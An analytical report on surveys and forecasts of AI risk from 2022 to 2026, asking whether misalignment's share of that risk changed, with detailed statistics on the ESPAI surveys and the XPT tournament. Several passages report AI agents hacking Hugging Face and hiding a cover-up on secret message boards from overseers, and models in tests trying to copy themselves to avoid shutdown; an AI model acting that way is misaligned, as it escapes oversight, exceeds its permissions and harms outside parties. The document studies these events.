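# Has the share of AI risk attributed to misalignment changed? Surveys and forecasts, 2022 to 2026

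## What is the misalignment share of AI risk, and how is it said to have changed?

The misalignment share of AI risk is the probability of a catastrophe caused by misalignment divided by the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI in any way. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. In forecasting studies, a catastrophe usually means that more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. Someone who sees an 8% chance of an AI catastrophe, and a 4% chance of one through misalignment, puts the misalignment share at 50%.

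Since 2022, several groups have surveyed AI researchers, forecasters and AI safety specialists about these dangers. Commentators have said that, over the same years, worry about misaligned AI declined relative to other worries, then rose again in the summer of 2026. They may be right, but their account rests mostly on impressions of who was winning an argument, and it treats several quantities as one, though they can move in opposite directions.

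### Four kinds of danger

In the best-known recent case of misalignment, hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was evaluating the agents. The OpenAI researchers running the test did not know about the hack as it happened, according to a September 2026 Bloomberg article that Insider.gr carried in Greek. The agents planned the hack and a cover-up on secret message boards they had built, according to The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*. They were pursuing a goal that people had set, but in a way nobody had asked for.

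Misuse means people deliberately using an AI system to cause harm. A typical example, from Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*, is a person who uses a capable system to create new viruses. The harm occurs because the system does what its user wants.

Structural risk is the risk of harm from competition, dependence or shifts of power, rather than from a single faulty system or malicious user. According to the University of Chicago, Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors built a model of firms racing to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that perform a wide range of mental tasks at or beyond human level. A firm cannot use the same resources to move faster and to make its systems safer. If every firm fears falling behind, each can make a defensible choice and all can still end up with less safety than they wanted.

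Loss of control means that humans become unable to direct or stop advanced AI systems. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) gives the usual picture of a rogue system that evades oversight, copies itself and resists shutdown. Survey questions about AI often use this phrase where a specialist might say misalignment, but the two are only close in meaning. The Hugging Face agents were misaligned, but they did not cause humanity to lose the ability to stop AI systems. Newspapers use the phrase more loosely, and the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* counts hacks of this kind as "loss-of-control incidents". Loss of control can also happen without misalignment. Some researchers worry about enfeeblement, in which people hand over one decision after another until they can no longer set their own course. Every machine involved could be following its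 instructions, so the cause would be structural.

Some harm fits none of these categories. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, forecasters considered AI-driven events that kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage, and most commonly expected them to arise from errors that AI introduces. An AI system can get a calculation wrong without having acquired a goal of its own, so whether respondents count such an accident as misalignment depends on how broadly they define the term.

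### Where the categories overlap

Suppose a criminal tells an AI system to disable one company's network, and the system also disables the hospitals that share the network's equipment because this makes the attack more thorough. The attack starts as misuse, but the system exceeds its instructions when it attacks the hospitals, and the criminal may not have expected it to.

A misaligned system could also cause harm through a person. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a group that writes AI forecasts, told Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that a much smarter system could trick someone into building and releasing a deadly virus. The person would do the damage, but the aim would be the system's. Even careful explainers blur the line between misuse and misalignment. Scribner separates humans weaponizing AI from humans losing control of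 it, but then lists developing weapons "for nefarious actors" among the things a rogue AI might do.

The misalignment share depends heavily on how mixed cases are classified. Suppose a forecaster sees a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe, made up of 4 percentage points from misalignment alone, 3 from misuse alone and 3 from cases involving both. Asked about each danger separately, the forecaster answers 7% for misalignment and 6% for misuse, which add up to more than 10% because both include the mixed cases. The same forecast gives a misalignment share of 70% if mixed cases count as misalignment and 40% if they don't.

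A similar difficulty affects expert estimates from MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, which Scribner reproduces. They put the likelihood of catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 at 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities, 21% for cyberattacks and weapons, and 12.8% for false information. One event could easily fall into both of the first two categories, so adding the estimates would not give a valid total for calculating shares.

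### How the share behaves

The formula is short:

misalignment share = probability of catastrophe through misalignment ÷ probability of catastrophe from all AI causes

Misalignment's share of AI risk is a ratio, so it can fall even as the estimated probability of a misalignment catastrophe rises. For example, a forecaster might put misalignment at 4% out of a total risk of 8%, a share of 50%, and a year later at 5% out of 12.5%, a share of 40%. The share fell because the forecaster's estimate for all other AI risks rose faster, from 4% to 7.5%. A headline saying that experts "worry less about misalignment" would be wrong about this forecaster. The share can also rise when the forecaster thinks every risk has become less likely. A move from 4% out of 8% to 3% out of 4% would raise it from 50% to 75%.

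Surveys tend to publish medians, the middle answer when all answers are put in order. Dividing the median for misalignment by the median for total AI risk does not necessarily give the median of the respondents' individual shares.

| Respondent | Misalignment | All AI causes | Own share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 2% | 50% |
| B | 2% | 20% | 10% |
| C | 9% | 10% | 90% |

The median answer on misalignment is 2% and the median total is 10%, so the ratio of medians is 20%. The median of the three people's own shares is 50%. The 20% comes from dividing B's answer on misalignment by C's total, and none of the three people's own shares is 20%.

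The ratio of medians can also change when no one's share does. If B doubles both estimates, to 4% for misalignment and 40% in total, B's share is still 10%. The median for misalignment rises to 4% and the median total stays at 10%, so the ratio of medians rises from 20% to 40%, while the median share remains at 50%. Detecting this requires the individual answers, which a published pair of medians does not include.

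Other numbers in the debate do not measure the misalignment share. The AI share is the probability of an AI catastrophe divided by the probability of catastrophe from any cause, including nuclear war and pandemics, so it can change without any change of view about misalignment. A survey may ask how concerned people are, on a scale from "not at all" to "extremely", or where they would like research money to go. Someone may want more money for work on misuse because it seems neglected or easier to fix, while still thinking misalignment is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

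P(doom) is shorthand for a person's probability that AI brings about an existential catastrophe. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) calls the term "suddenly mainstream". At best, p(doom) supplies the denominator of the misalignment share. Definitions of doom also vary, as Scribner points out: some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. The share cannot be calculated by combining one person's estimate with another's. For example, *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris's figure for severe harm from misalignment within a year next to an Anthropic researcher's figure for extinction by AI within a decade. The two figures concern different outcomes over different periods, so their ratio would be meaningless.

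Some critics object to the underlying probabilities. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay written in 2024 and reposted in 2026, argues that no validated model or method supports them. A share calculated from two such probabilities is no more reliable. This is a strong objection to using the share as an estimate of danger, but a weaker one to using it as a record of opinion, since people can hold and change guesses whether or not the guesses are any good.

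### The reported fall and return

Fear of an AI catastrophe faded at first. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse? (2026)*, dated 24 March, opens with the open letter for a pause on AI development that more than 30,000 people had signed a few years earlier. It then describes how the public started using AI for work and school and stopped talking about the end of the world. In the September article that Insider.gr carried, Bloomberg's journalists wrote that for most of the previous two years the "doomers", who predict an AI catastrophe, had seemed to be losing the argument, and that most attention had gone to AI's economic promise and economic dangers.

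A more technical version of the claim attributes the fall to the models themselves. The language models of 2023 and 2024 mostly followed instructions given in ordinary words. They looked steerable, so a machine misunderstanding its makers came to seem less likely than a person deliberately misusing an obedient one. This version is plausible, and it concerns the misalignment share itself. The fall also comes earlier than in Bloomberg's version, which covers the two years from about autumn 2024. A 2023 survey could therefore support the technical version but have no bearing on Bloomberg's.

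The second half of the story concerns behaviour in laboratory tests and a run of incidents in 2026. The Hindustan Times explainer notes that models in these tests have learned to seek power and have tried to avoid shutdown, for instance by attempting to copy themselves to another server. After OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face in late July, Anthropic reported that its own agents had hacked four other companies, and Meta reported that its agents had hacked one. According to The Nation, a fuller report in late August put the swarm at about 1,200 agents. In early September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, warning publicly that the leading companies were gambling with people's lives. Bloomberg's journalists concluded that the doomers were back.

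Hanania (2026), in *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?*, agrees that such fears spread after the Hugging Face incident but thinks the reaction was overdone. He compares many of the worrying incidents to crash tests on cars without seatbelts or airbags. Observers see that the crashes would have been fatal and wrongly conclude that cars are inherently unsafe. An expert who accepts this comparison could read all the incident reports without changing their estimates.

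Some of the laboratory evidence came too early to fit the story well. Bloomberg acknowledges that models were already showing a tendency to scheme during the two years when the doomers were losing. If deceptive behaviour in tests changed expert opinion, some of that change should have come before the summer of 2026.

Most of these sources describe what people are talking about, which can change without any change in their estimates of catastrophe. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) attributes the earlier backlash against AI to lost jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centres, none of which is an alternative cause of mass death that could reduce misalignment's share of the risk. Bloomberg's journalists cited estimates from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts and forecasters, but the institute collected them in late spring, before the incidents. When panelists explained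 how AI might cause mass deaths, they mentioned engineered pathogens, autonomous weapons and nuclear escalation as well as a rogue AI. The estimates give only the total probability of an AI catastrophe and do not divide it among these causes.

### Rival explanations

The simplest explanation for a swing in the share is that people changed their minds, and some clearly did. *The Education of a Doomer (2026)* describes a move from general optimism about AI to extreme concern, and *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* reports a similar change caused by the agent incidents. But neither shows a higher misalignment share. The first lists changed views on economics and people's deference to AI as well as on alignment, and the second reports a stronger belief that AI companies cannot regulate themselves, which is closer to a structural worry. If changed beliefs explain the swing, people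 who answered the same question before and after the relevant events should give different shares, and the change should appear among people who were never in the news.

A survey average can also change because different people answered. Suppose safety specialists hold a misalignment share of 60% and other AI researchers 20%. A sample with equal numbers of each averages 40%. If the next sample is one quarter specialists, the average drops to 30% even though nobody has changed their mind. Groups do differ in practice. In the institute's spring figures, as reported by Insider.gr, the median AI expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 5%, and the median superforecaster, a generalist with a proven record on short-range questions, put it at 2.4%. If a change in respondents explains a shift in the average, people who took part in both rounds should have kept the same views, and reweighting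 the later sample to match the earlier one should remove most of the difference.

The reported share may instead have changed because the survey questions did. A survey that replaces "misaligned AI" with "loss of control" will also count people who fear enfeeblement. One that asks respondents to divide 100 points among several causes forces their answers to add up to 100, which separate probability questions do not. If the questions explain the change, the share should jump when the new questionnaire is introduced, and a similar gap should appear when researchers randomly assign the two versions to similar people in the same month.

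Alternatively, a few prominent people may have been enough to cause the swing. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) asks why Coxon's resignation spread so far when so many earlier warnings had not. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes millions of people discovering that week that leading AI researchers routinely calculate the odds of extinction, which the researchers had already been doing. Concern among experts may likewise have persisted through the years when it drew less attention. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* is based on interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety and governance. Policymakers seemed to have stopped listening to them, and several recent developments had persuaded them that AGI was further off, but they were still convinced that it would be incredibly dangerous. If prominence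 explains the swing, press coverage should rise and fall sharply while survey answers barely move.

These explanations could all be true, in different years and for different groups. To separate them, researchers would need to survey the same people repeatedly, asking the same two questions each time, one about the risk from misalignment and one about the risk from all AI causes. They would also need to publish each person's ratio of the first answer to the second, and run at least one round before July 2026 and one after.

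## What did repeated surveys of AI researchers find between 2022 and 2024?

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) comes closest to that design. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and asked AI researchers about the risk from AI as a whole and the risk from losing control of it. The wording hardly changed between rounds. But AI Impacts put the two questions to different people and drew a new sample each time, so nobody can calculate what share of the risk any one respondent attributed to misalignment.

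The series can still track how much AI researchers as a group feared loss of control between the summer of 2022 and the end of 2024, and it shows little sign that this fear declined. The only clear fall was in answers to a broader question about bad outcomes, and the estimated risk from AI was slightly higher in the last round than before.

### How AI Impacts ran the survey

In 2022 AI Impacts invited a random half of the researchers who had published the previous year at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. From 2023 it invited authors from six venues, adding three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 2023 survey invited more than three times as many people as the 2022 survey, from a wider range of specialities. A peer-reviewed version by Grace, Sandkühler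 and colleagues followed in October 2025 and also covers the 2022 round. AI Impacts published the 2024 results only in September 2026, and Portfolio, a Hungarian financial news site, summarised them.

| Round | When people answered | Whom AI Impacts invited | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12 June to 3 August | half of the authors at two venues | 738 |
| 2023 | 5 to 24 October | authors at six venues | 2,778 |
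| 2024 | December | authors at six venues | 2,052, of which 1,580 counted |

About 15% of the people with a working email address replied in 2023, and about 10% of those invited replied in 2024. Before the main 2023 survey, AI Impacts tested it on two small groups, offering $50 to one and nothing to the other. The group offered $50 replied at a much higher rate, so AI Impacts offered everyone that amount in the main survey.

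Almost nobody saw the whole questionnaire. To keep it short, AI Impacts gave most questions to a random subset of respondents, and it wrote some questions in several versions to find out how much the phrasing mattered. The questions about extinction came in three versions, and each respondent saw only one of them:

- The general question asks for the probability that "future AI advances" cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".
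- The control question is the same except for the cause, which becomes "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".
- The hundred-year question, which AI Impacts added in 2023, is the general question with a deadline of 100 years.

Severe disempowerment here means a permanent loss of human control over the future, whereas the forecasting studies define catastrophe by deaths alone. If AI systems permanently ran the world while everyone stayed alive and well fed, that might meet AI Impacts' definition but would not be a catastrophe in the forecasting studies. An engineered pandemic that killed a fifth of humanity would count only under the forecasting studies' definition if people rebuilt afterward.

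Because each person saw a version chosen at random, the three groups should hold much the same views on average. If their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the wording caused the difference. Dividing people this way makes each group small. Of the 738 people who replied in 2022, only 149 answered the general question and 162 the control question.

### The extinction answers, year by year

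| Question | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | median 5%, mean 15.7% (149 people) | median 5%, mean 16.2% (1,321 people) | median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Control | median 10%, mean 20.5% (162 people) | median 10%, mean 19.4% (661 people) | in the combined figure |
| Hundred-year | no such question | median 5%, mean 14.4% (655 people) | in the combined figure |
| All three combined | | mean 16.6% (2,637 people) | mean 18.2% (1,489 people) |

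The combined figure for 2023 is the average of that year's three means, weighted by the number of respondents. For 2024, Portfolio reports one result for the general question and another for all three versions combined. The Czech technology site SMARTmania reports the same results, rounded, in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

The means are well above the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. An answer of 90% raises the mean much more than an answer of 15% does, but both have the same effect on the median.

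The control question matters most for the reported fall in worry about misalignment, since its wording is the closest in the series. Between 2022 and 2023 its mean went down by 1.1 percentage points. Answers to it ranged so widely, though, that a group of 162 people could easily have produced an average two points higher or lower by luck. Statisticians measure this luck with the standard error. For the difference between two separate samples it depends on how spread out the answers are (the standard deviation, SD) and how many people gave them (n):

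standard error = √(SD₁²/n₁ + SD₂²/n₂) = √(26.2²/162 + 26.0²/661) ≈ 2.3 points

This difference is about half a standard error, and anything smaller than about two standard errors is hard to distinguish from chance. The result for the general question moved in the opposite direction, rising by 0.5 points with a standard error of 1.9, which is also indistinguishable from no change. Grace and colleagues call the results for the two years very similar.

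Views may still have shifted a little. With a standard error of 2.3 points, the data fit anything from a fall of about 5.6 points to a rise of about 3.4. A real drop from 20% to 16% could have gone unnoticed, but not one from 20% to 10%. If the technical explanation were right, and obedient language models had made misalignment look unlikely, the drop by October 2023 should have been fairly large, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 had both come out since the previous round.

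Over those fourteen months, researchers moved their forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) thirteen years earlier, while their estimates of extinction risk stayed about the same. AI Impacts defined HLMI as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. Grace and colleagues found this change far too large to be chance among the respondents they tested, so the questionnaire could detect a big shift in opinion.

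The combined figure for 2024 allows a rough estimate of the mean answer to the control question. In 2023, half of the respondents got the general question and a quarter got each of the others. If AI Impacts kept that split, the control and hundred-year questions together averaged about 18.1% in 2024, up from 16.9% the year before. If the hundred-year mean stayed at 14.4%, the control mean rose to about 21.8%. For the control mean to have dropped to 17%, the hundred-year mean would have had to rise to about 19.2%, which is higher than the mean for the same question without a deadline. Adding a deadline should not raise the probability, although answers to these questions are not always logical. It therefore looks unlikely that fear of losing control had fallen much by December 2024.

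### Why the control question gives no share

Dividing the control answer by the general answer does not give a valid share of AI risk from loss of control, because the result is above 100%. The means give 131% for 2022 (20.5 ÷ 15.7) and 120% for 2023 (19.4 ÷ 16.2), and the medians give 200% in both years. Extinction caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI, so the control answer should be no higher than the general answer.

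In 2023 the mean answer to the control question was 3.2 points above the mean answer to the general question, with a standard error of 1.2. In the smaller samples of 2022 the gap was 4.8 points, with a standard error of 2.7. No respondent saw both questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the gap is too large to attribute to chance differences between the two groups. Researchers gave the narrower event a higher probability because of the way AI Impacts described it.

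We can only guess why they did so. Naming a cause may make the outcome easier to imagine. A researcher asked about "future AI advances" has to think of a route to extinction, and may answer 2% if none comes to mind. The control question supplies a route. Respondents may also have seen little difference between losing control of advanced AI and being disempowered, so those who expected the first would readily accept the second. And some may have read the question as conditional, asking how likely extinction is if we can't control these systems. A researcher who thinks loss of control is improbable but usually fatal would give a low answer to the question as AI Impacts wrote it and a high answer to the conditional one.

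Answers from two separate groups can still be compared if people were assigned to the questions at random, because each group's mean is then a fair estimate of what the other group would have answered. The ratio of the two means can describe researchers as a whole, though not individually, but only if respondents treat the narrower event as part of the broader one. Here they did not, so the drop in the ratio from 131% to 120% should not be taken as a sign that loss of control became a smaller part of researchers' worry. The drop is also only about half its standard error.

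Even if the two answers were coherent, the control question would not isolate misalignment. It counts every way people might become unable to direct AI, including enfeeblement, which can happen without misaligned AI. Its answers would set an upper limit on the risk of extinction or disempowerment from misalignment only if every such disaster involved a loss of control, which is likely but is an assumption.

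### The fall in "extremely bad" outcomes

The mean probability that AI researchers gave to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome fell clearly, from 14% among 559 respondents in 2022 to 9% among 2,704 in 2023, according to Grace and colleagues. The share who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. In both years, AI Impacts asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point and to divide 100% among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

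The 5-point fall in the mean, from 14% to 9%, is too large to be due to chance. The standard error of the difference is at most about 1.6 points, the value it would have if everyone had answered either 0% or 100%, so the fall is at least three times the standard error.

The larger set of venues could explain the fall from 14% to 9%, since researchers at the four new ones may be less worried than those at NeurIPS and ICML. Grace and colleagues compared the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML with the full sample and found very similar opinions on the questions they checked. In the journal version, they say that respondents from the old and new venues had similar opinions to each other, without limiting the claim to those questions. If half of the 2023 respondents came from the original two conferences and still averaged 14%, the other half would need to average 4% to bring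 the overall average down to 9%. Two groups that far apart would not normally be called similar, so the new venues probably account for a small part of the fall at most.

The fall may have other explanations. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) lists some changes to the order and flow of the questions, and what people have just read may affect how they answer a question about ruin. The $50 payment may have brought in researchers with less interest in the subject. Some of the fall may also reflect a real change in opinion, with researchers less inclined to expect the worst after a year of using chatbots.

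Even a real fall would be weak evidence of less concern about misalignment, because the category includes every route from HLMI to disaster, including misuse and war. The average probability of extreme outcomes, both good and bad, fell slightly between the two rounds. This looks more like respondents moving towards the middle of the scale than worrying less about one particular danger. The median answer for "extremely bad" also stayed the same, so the shift was mostly among the more pessimistic respondents.

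The fall is also hard to reconcile with the answers to the extinction questions. If researchers had become five points less worried about extinction-level outcomes, the mean answer to the general question should have fallen by most of that amount. Instead it rose by half a point, and with a standard error of 1.9, a fall of five points is well outside the range consistent with the samples. The total risk and the control answer come from different kinds of question, so they can't be used to compute misalignment's share of the risk. If they could, the share would have risen, because the total fell by a third while the control answer stayed the same. Reading that fall as evidence that misalignment had become a smaller part of the risk is at least as mistaken as computing a share this way.

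### The rise at the end of 2024

The median answer to the general question doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in December 2024. The mean rose much less, from 16.2% to 18.3%.

Medians jump like this because people answer in round numbers. Very few researchers write 7% or 8%, so the median stays at 5% until about half of the group answers 10% or more, and then it moves straight to 10%. Near that point, the median can double when only a few respondents in every hundred move from 5% to 10%. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on which of the three questions they saw, and only the question about control had a median of 10%. In 2024, the figure was 51% for the three questions together, according to Portfolio.

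The means suggest a modest increase, close to the limit of what the samples can detect. The average across all three questions rose from 16.6% to 18.2%. If answers were about as spread out in 2024 as in 2023, the standard error of that rise is roughly 0.8 points, so the rise is about twice what chance would typically produce. A few other answers moved in the same direction. The share of researchers who said "much slower" AI progress would make them most optimistic rose from 5% in 2023 to 9% in 2024, and the share who wanted faster progress fell from 38% to 34%.

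Researchers still disagreed very widely. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania notes that in December 2024 a quarter of researchers put the risk at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 25% or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything. That is fair as a conclusion about the level of risk, but the disagreement is less of a problem for comparing years, because a large enough survey can estimate the average of a divided group quite accurately.

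A change in who answered could also have produced a rise of this size. The response rate dropped from 15% to 10%. AI Impacts later removed 472 of the 2,052 replies, nearly a quarter, because it had invited those people by mistake. AI Impacts also thinks that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies have been publishing less at the six venues. It is hard to say which way these factors would push the average, but together they could well move it by 1.6 points.

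In December 2024, researchers answering in private gave slightly higher estimates of AI risk than a year earlier. Taken at face value, this rise fits poorly with the story of a long decline in worry, because it came near the start of the two years in which, according to Bloomberg, the doomers seemed to be losing the argument. But the researchers were estimating the risk from AI as a whole, and misuse or an arms race might explain the increase as easily as misalignment.

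### Bad goals and dangerous groups

The series comes closest to comparing misalignment with misuse directly in a set of questions about concern. In 2023 AI Impacts described eleven scenarios to 1,345 researchers and asked how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. One scenario was a powerful AI system with wrongly set goals, which amounts to misalignment, and another was AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, which is misuse.

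In both 2023 and 2024, more researchers were concerned about misuse than about AI with wrongly set goals. In 2023, according to Grace and colleagues, 73% thought that misuse by dangerous groups deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. The figure for wrongly set goals was between 30% and 71%, because no scenario scored below 30% and the fifth most worrying scenario, which ranked above it, reached 71%. In 2024, according to Portfolio, the figure for wrongly set goals was 46%, while those for dangerous groups, authoritarian control and growing inequality were all between 69% and 72%.

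The gap of at least 23 points in 2024 is large, and it fits the part of the reported story in which people with bad intentions came to seem more worrying than disobedient machines. But the surveys don't show whether the gap had grown, and researchers may have ranked misuse above misalignment all along. Concern about dangerous groups fell by one to four points between 2023 and 2024, which is small enough to be mostly sampling error. The 2023 figure for wrongly set goals could be anywhere from about 30% to 71%, so it may have been higher or lower than the 2024 figure of 46%. There is no 2022 figure to compare, because AI Impacts first asked about this range of risks in 2023.

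Concern also differs from probability. Grace and colleagues point out that a researcher might call a scenario concerning because it would be disastrous, because it is likely, or both, and that readers can't tell which from the answers. The spread of false information topped the list in both years, at 86% and then 83%. Hardly anyone expects deepfakes to cause human extinction, but they are already common, and that seems to be enough for a high rating. The list puts deepfakes above engineered viruses, so it can't be a ranking of causes of mass death, and the position of misalignment in it is weak evidence about the misalignment share.

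AI Impacts also asked researchers in 2023 what the most advanced AI systems of 2043 would be like, which bears more directly on how they imagine misalignment. Some 82% thought it likely or very likely that at least some systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals, and 69% that they would often behave in ways that surprise humans. Taking actions to attain power, which many arguments for extinction depend on, was the only one of eleven traits whose median answer was below an even chance. Only 20% gave better than even odds that users in 2028 would be able to learn an AI system's true reasons for a choice.

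### Stuart Russell's version of the problem

Other questions concerned misalignment but did not mention extinction. Respondents read a short argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about why very capable AI could be dangerous even if it never becomes conscious or malicious. Russell argues that the goals people give a system may not match human values, which are very hard to write down. He adds that any sufficiently capable system will try to keep itself running and acquire resources, because both help it complete its task.

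Russell adds a mathematical reason to expect bad results. If a system controls n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, where k < n, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. Suppose a system has to maximise a factory's output, and people forgot to include the nearby river in its objective. If dumping more waste in the river allows even slightly more production, the system has a reason to dump as much as it can, and nothing in its objective counts against doing so.

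AI Impacts then asked researchers whether the argument points at an important problem. In 2023, 13% of 1,322 researchers called it one of the most important problems in the field, 41% called it very important and 32% moderately important. Another 9% said it was not important, and 5% said it was not a real problem. Asked about its difficulty, 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI and 13% thought it was easier.

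The third question was how valuable it would be to work on the problem today. 31% of respondents said it would be more valuable than working on other problems, 30% said less, and 39% said about the same. Many researchers must have accepted that alignment is an important and difficult problem without wanting more effort spent on it than on others. They may have thought it was too early to make progress, or that the problem would be easier once the dangerous systems existed.

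The survey data on research priorities cover more of the period. AI Impacts asks whether society should prioritise AI safety research more than it does now, and defines this broadly as research aimed mainly at minimising the risks of AI. The share answering "more" or "much more" rose slightly between 2022 and 2023, to 70%, and was 72% in 2024. If anything, support for safety research grew a little while fear of AI was supposedly fading. But the definition covers work on bias and policy as well as alignment, so researchers could have shifted their concern from one danger to another without changing this number.

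### Critics and non-respondents

The survey has attracted two kinds of criticism, the first of which is about its questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how AI Impacts frames them, asking for the probability of extinction or something similarly severe. The article discusses the survey alongside effective altruism, a movement that tries to use resources to do the most good and has increasingly treated AI as a threat to human existence. Critics of the movement say its focus on speculative futures distracts from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

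The complaint about framing has some merit. A researcher who has never considered extinction by AI has to give a number anyway, and 0% may feel arrogant. The control question shows that changing a few words can move the mean by three to five points, so the 5% or 10% in the headlines deserves little trust as an estimate of how likely extinction is. It is more useful for tracking opinion over time, because AI Impacts used the same wording each year. If the wording adds five points to everyone's answer in both 2022 and 2023, the difference between the years is unaffected.

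The other criticism is that the researchers who replied may not be representative. In 2023, 85% of those invited did not take part, so the result could be badly wrong if their views differ from those of the participants. If they would have given an average answer of 5% to the general question, the mean for everyone invited would be 0.15 × 16.2 + 0.85 × 5, or about 6.7%, well under half of the published 16.2%. There is reason to suspect a difference in this direction, since Grace and colleagues found that participants who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher numbers, and such people might be more willing to take part.

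Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds, responds to critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, arguing that misunderstandings have made the method seem weaker than it is. She accepts part of the blame because the write-up of the 2022 survey was terse. She and her colleagues address non-response in more detail in their paper on the 2023 round. They described the survey only vaguely in the invitations, so people who were frightened of AI had little reason to reply more often than anyone else. They point out that low response rates are normal for surveys of this size, and that surveys sent to more than 20,000 people typically get replies from about 10%. They also looked for differences between people who replied and people who didn't, and found none that would change the results much.

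Their best evidence concerns seniority. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average invited researcher. Among those who did, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, compared with 58% of all participants. The figure was lower, at 48%, among participants who had spent twenty years or more in their current area. The overall result might have been a few points lower if AI Impacts had reached more of them.

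In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts also asked 671 respondents how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research. About 55% said "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". That result would be unlikely if researchers who took part to warn about AI had dominated the sample.

None of this rules out a bias that doesn't show up in citations or career length. Such a bias would distort the trend only if it changed between rounds. That is a minor worry for 2022 and 2023, when the main results barely moved. It is more serious for 2024, when the response rate fell by a third and the rise to be explained is small.

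The series contains no answers from 2025 or 2026. The results from December 2024 were still "coming soon" when AI Impacts posted Grace's FAQ on 31 October 2025, and by the time they appeared, OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic. The median of 10% comes from answers given nineteen months before the hack, but readers who saw it in September 2026 could easily have mistaken it for a reaction to those events.

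## What did the 2022 forecasting tournament and its follow-ups measure?

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) measured how likely participants thought an AI catastrophe was, but its questions did not divide that risk into misalignment, misuse and other causes. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022, overlapping with that year's AI Impacts survey. The tournament also asked about other threats to humanity, such as nuclear war, so its results can show roughly how much of the total danger participants attributed to AI. A few forecasters outside the tournament estimated the risk from misaligned AI specifically, but they gave no figure for total AI risk, so misalignment's share can't be calculated from their estimates either.

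### How the tournament worked

The institute recruited 169 people. About half were superforecasters, and the others were experts on AI or another large-scale threat, mostly from universities, research labs and think tanks. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. But 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, so those two numbers are probably swapped.

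Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the institute later merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and how everyone submitted individual forecasts again after a second debate. Each team also summarized its members' arguments for high and low numbers. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

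Accuracy is hard to reward when a question won't be resolved until 2100, so the institute used reciprocal scoring for the long-range questions. Participants gave their own probabilities and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would answer, and they were scored on how well they predicted others' answers. Someone who put the risk of extinction from AI at 10%, but correctly guessed that the typical superforecaster would say less than 1%, could score well without changing their own estimate. The institute also awarded prizes for good written arguments, to encourage participants to persuade each other.

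Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The organisers set 59 questions and asked each person to concentrate on at least 15. Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters more worried about AI, thought this spread the debate too thinly. In an account quoted on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, he says he would rather have argued about a few central disagreements, such as when AI of human-level generality would become dangerous if it was not aligned.

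### The answers on AI

The XPT defined catastrophe as more than 10% of humanity dying within five years, which is the usual threshold. It defined extinction as the world population falling below 5,000.

The median answers were as follows. The last two rows show the fifth of each group with the best reciprocal scores.

| Group | AI catastrophe by 2050 | AI catastrophe by 2100 | AI extinction by 2100 |
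|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (88 people) | 0.73% | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| AI experts (30 people, 29 on extinction) | 5% | 12% | 3% |
| Top-scoring superforecasters (16 people) | 0.46% | 1.82% | 0.088% |
| Top-scoring AI experts (5 people) | 0.5% | 3% | 0.24% |

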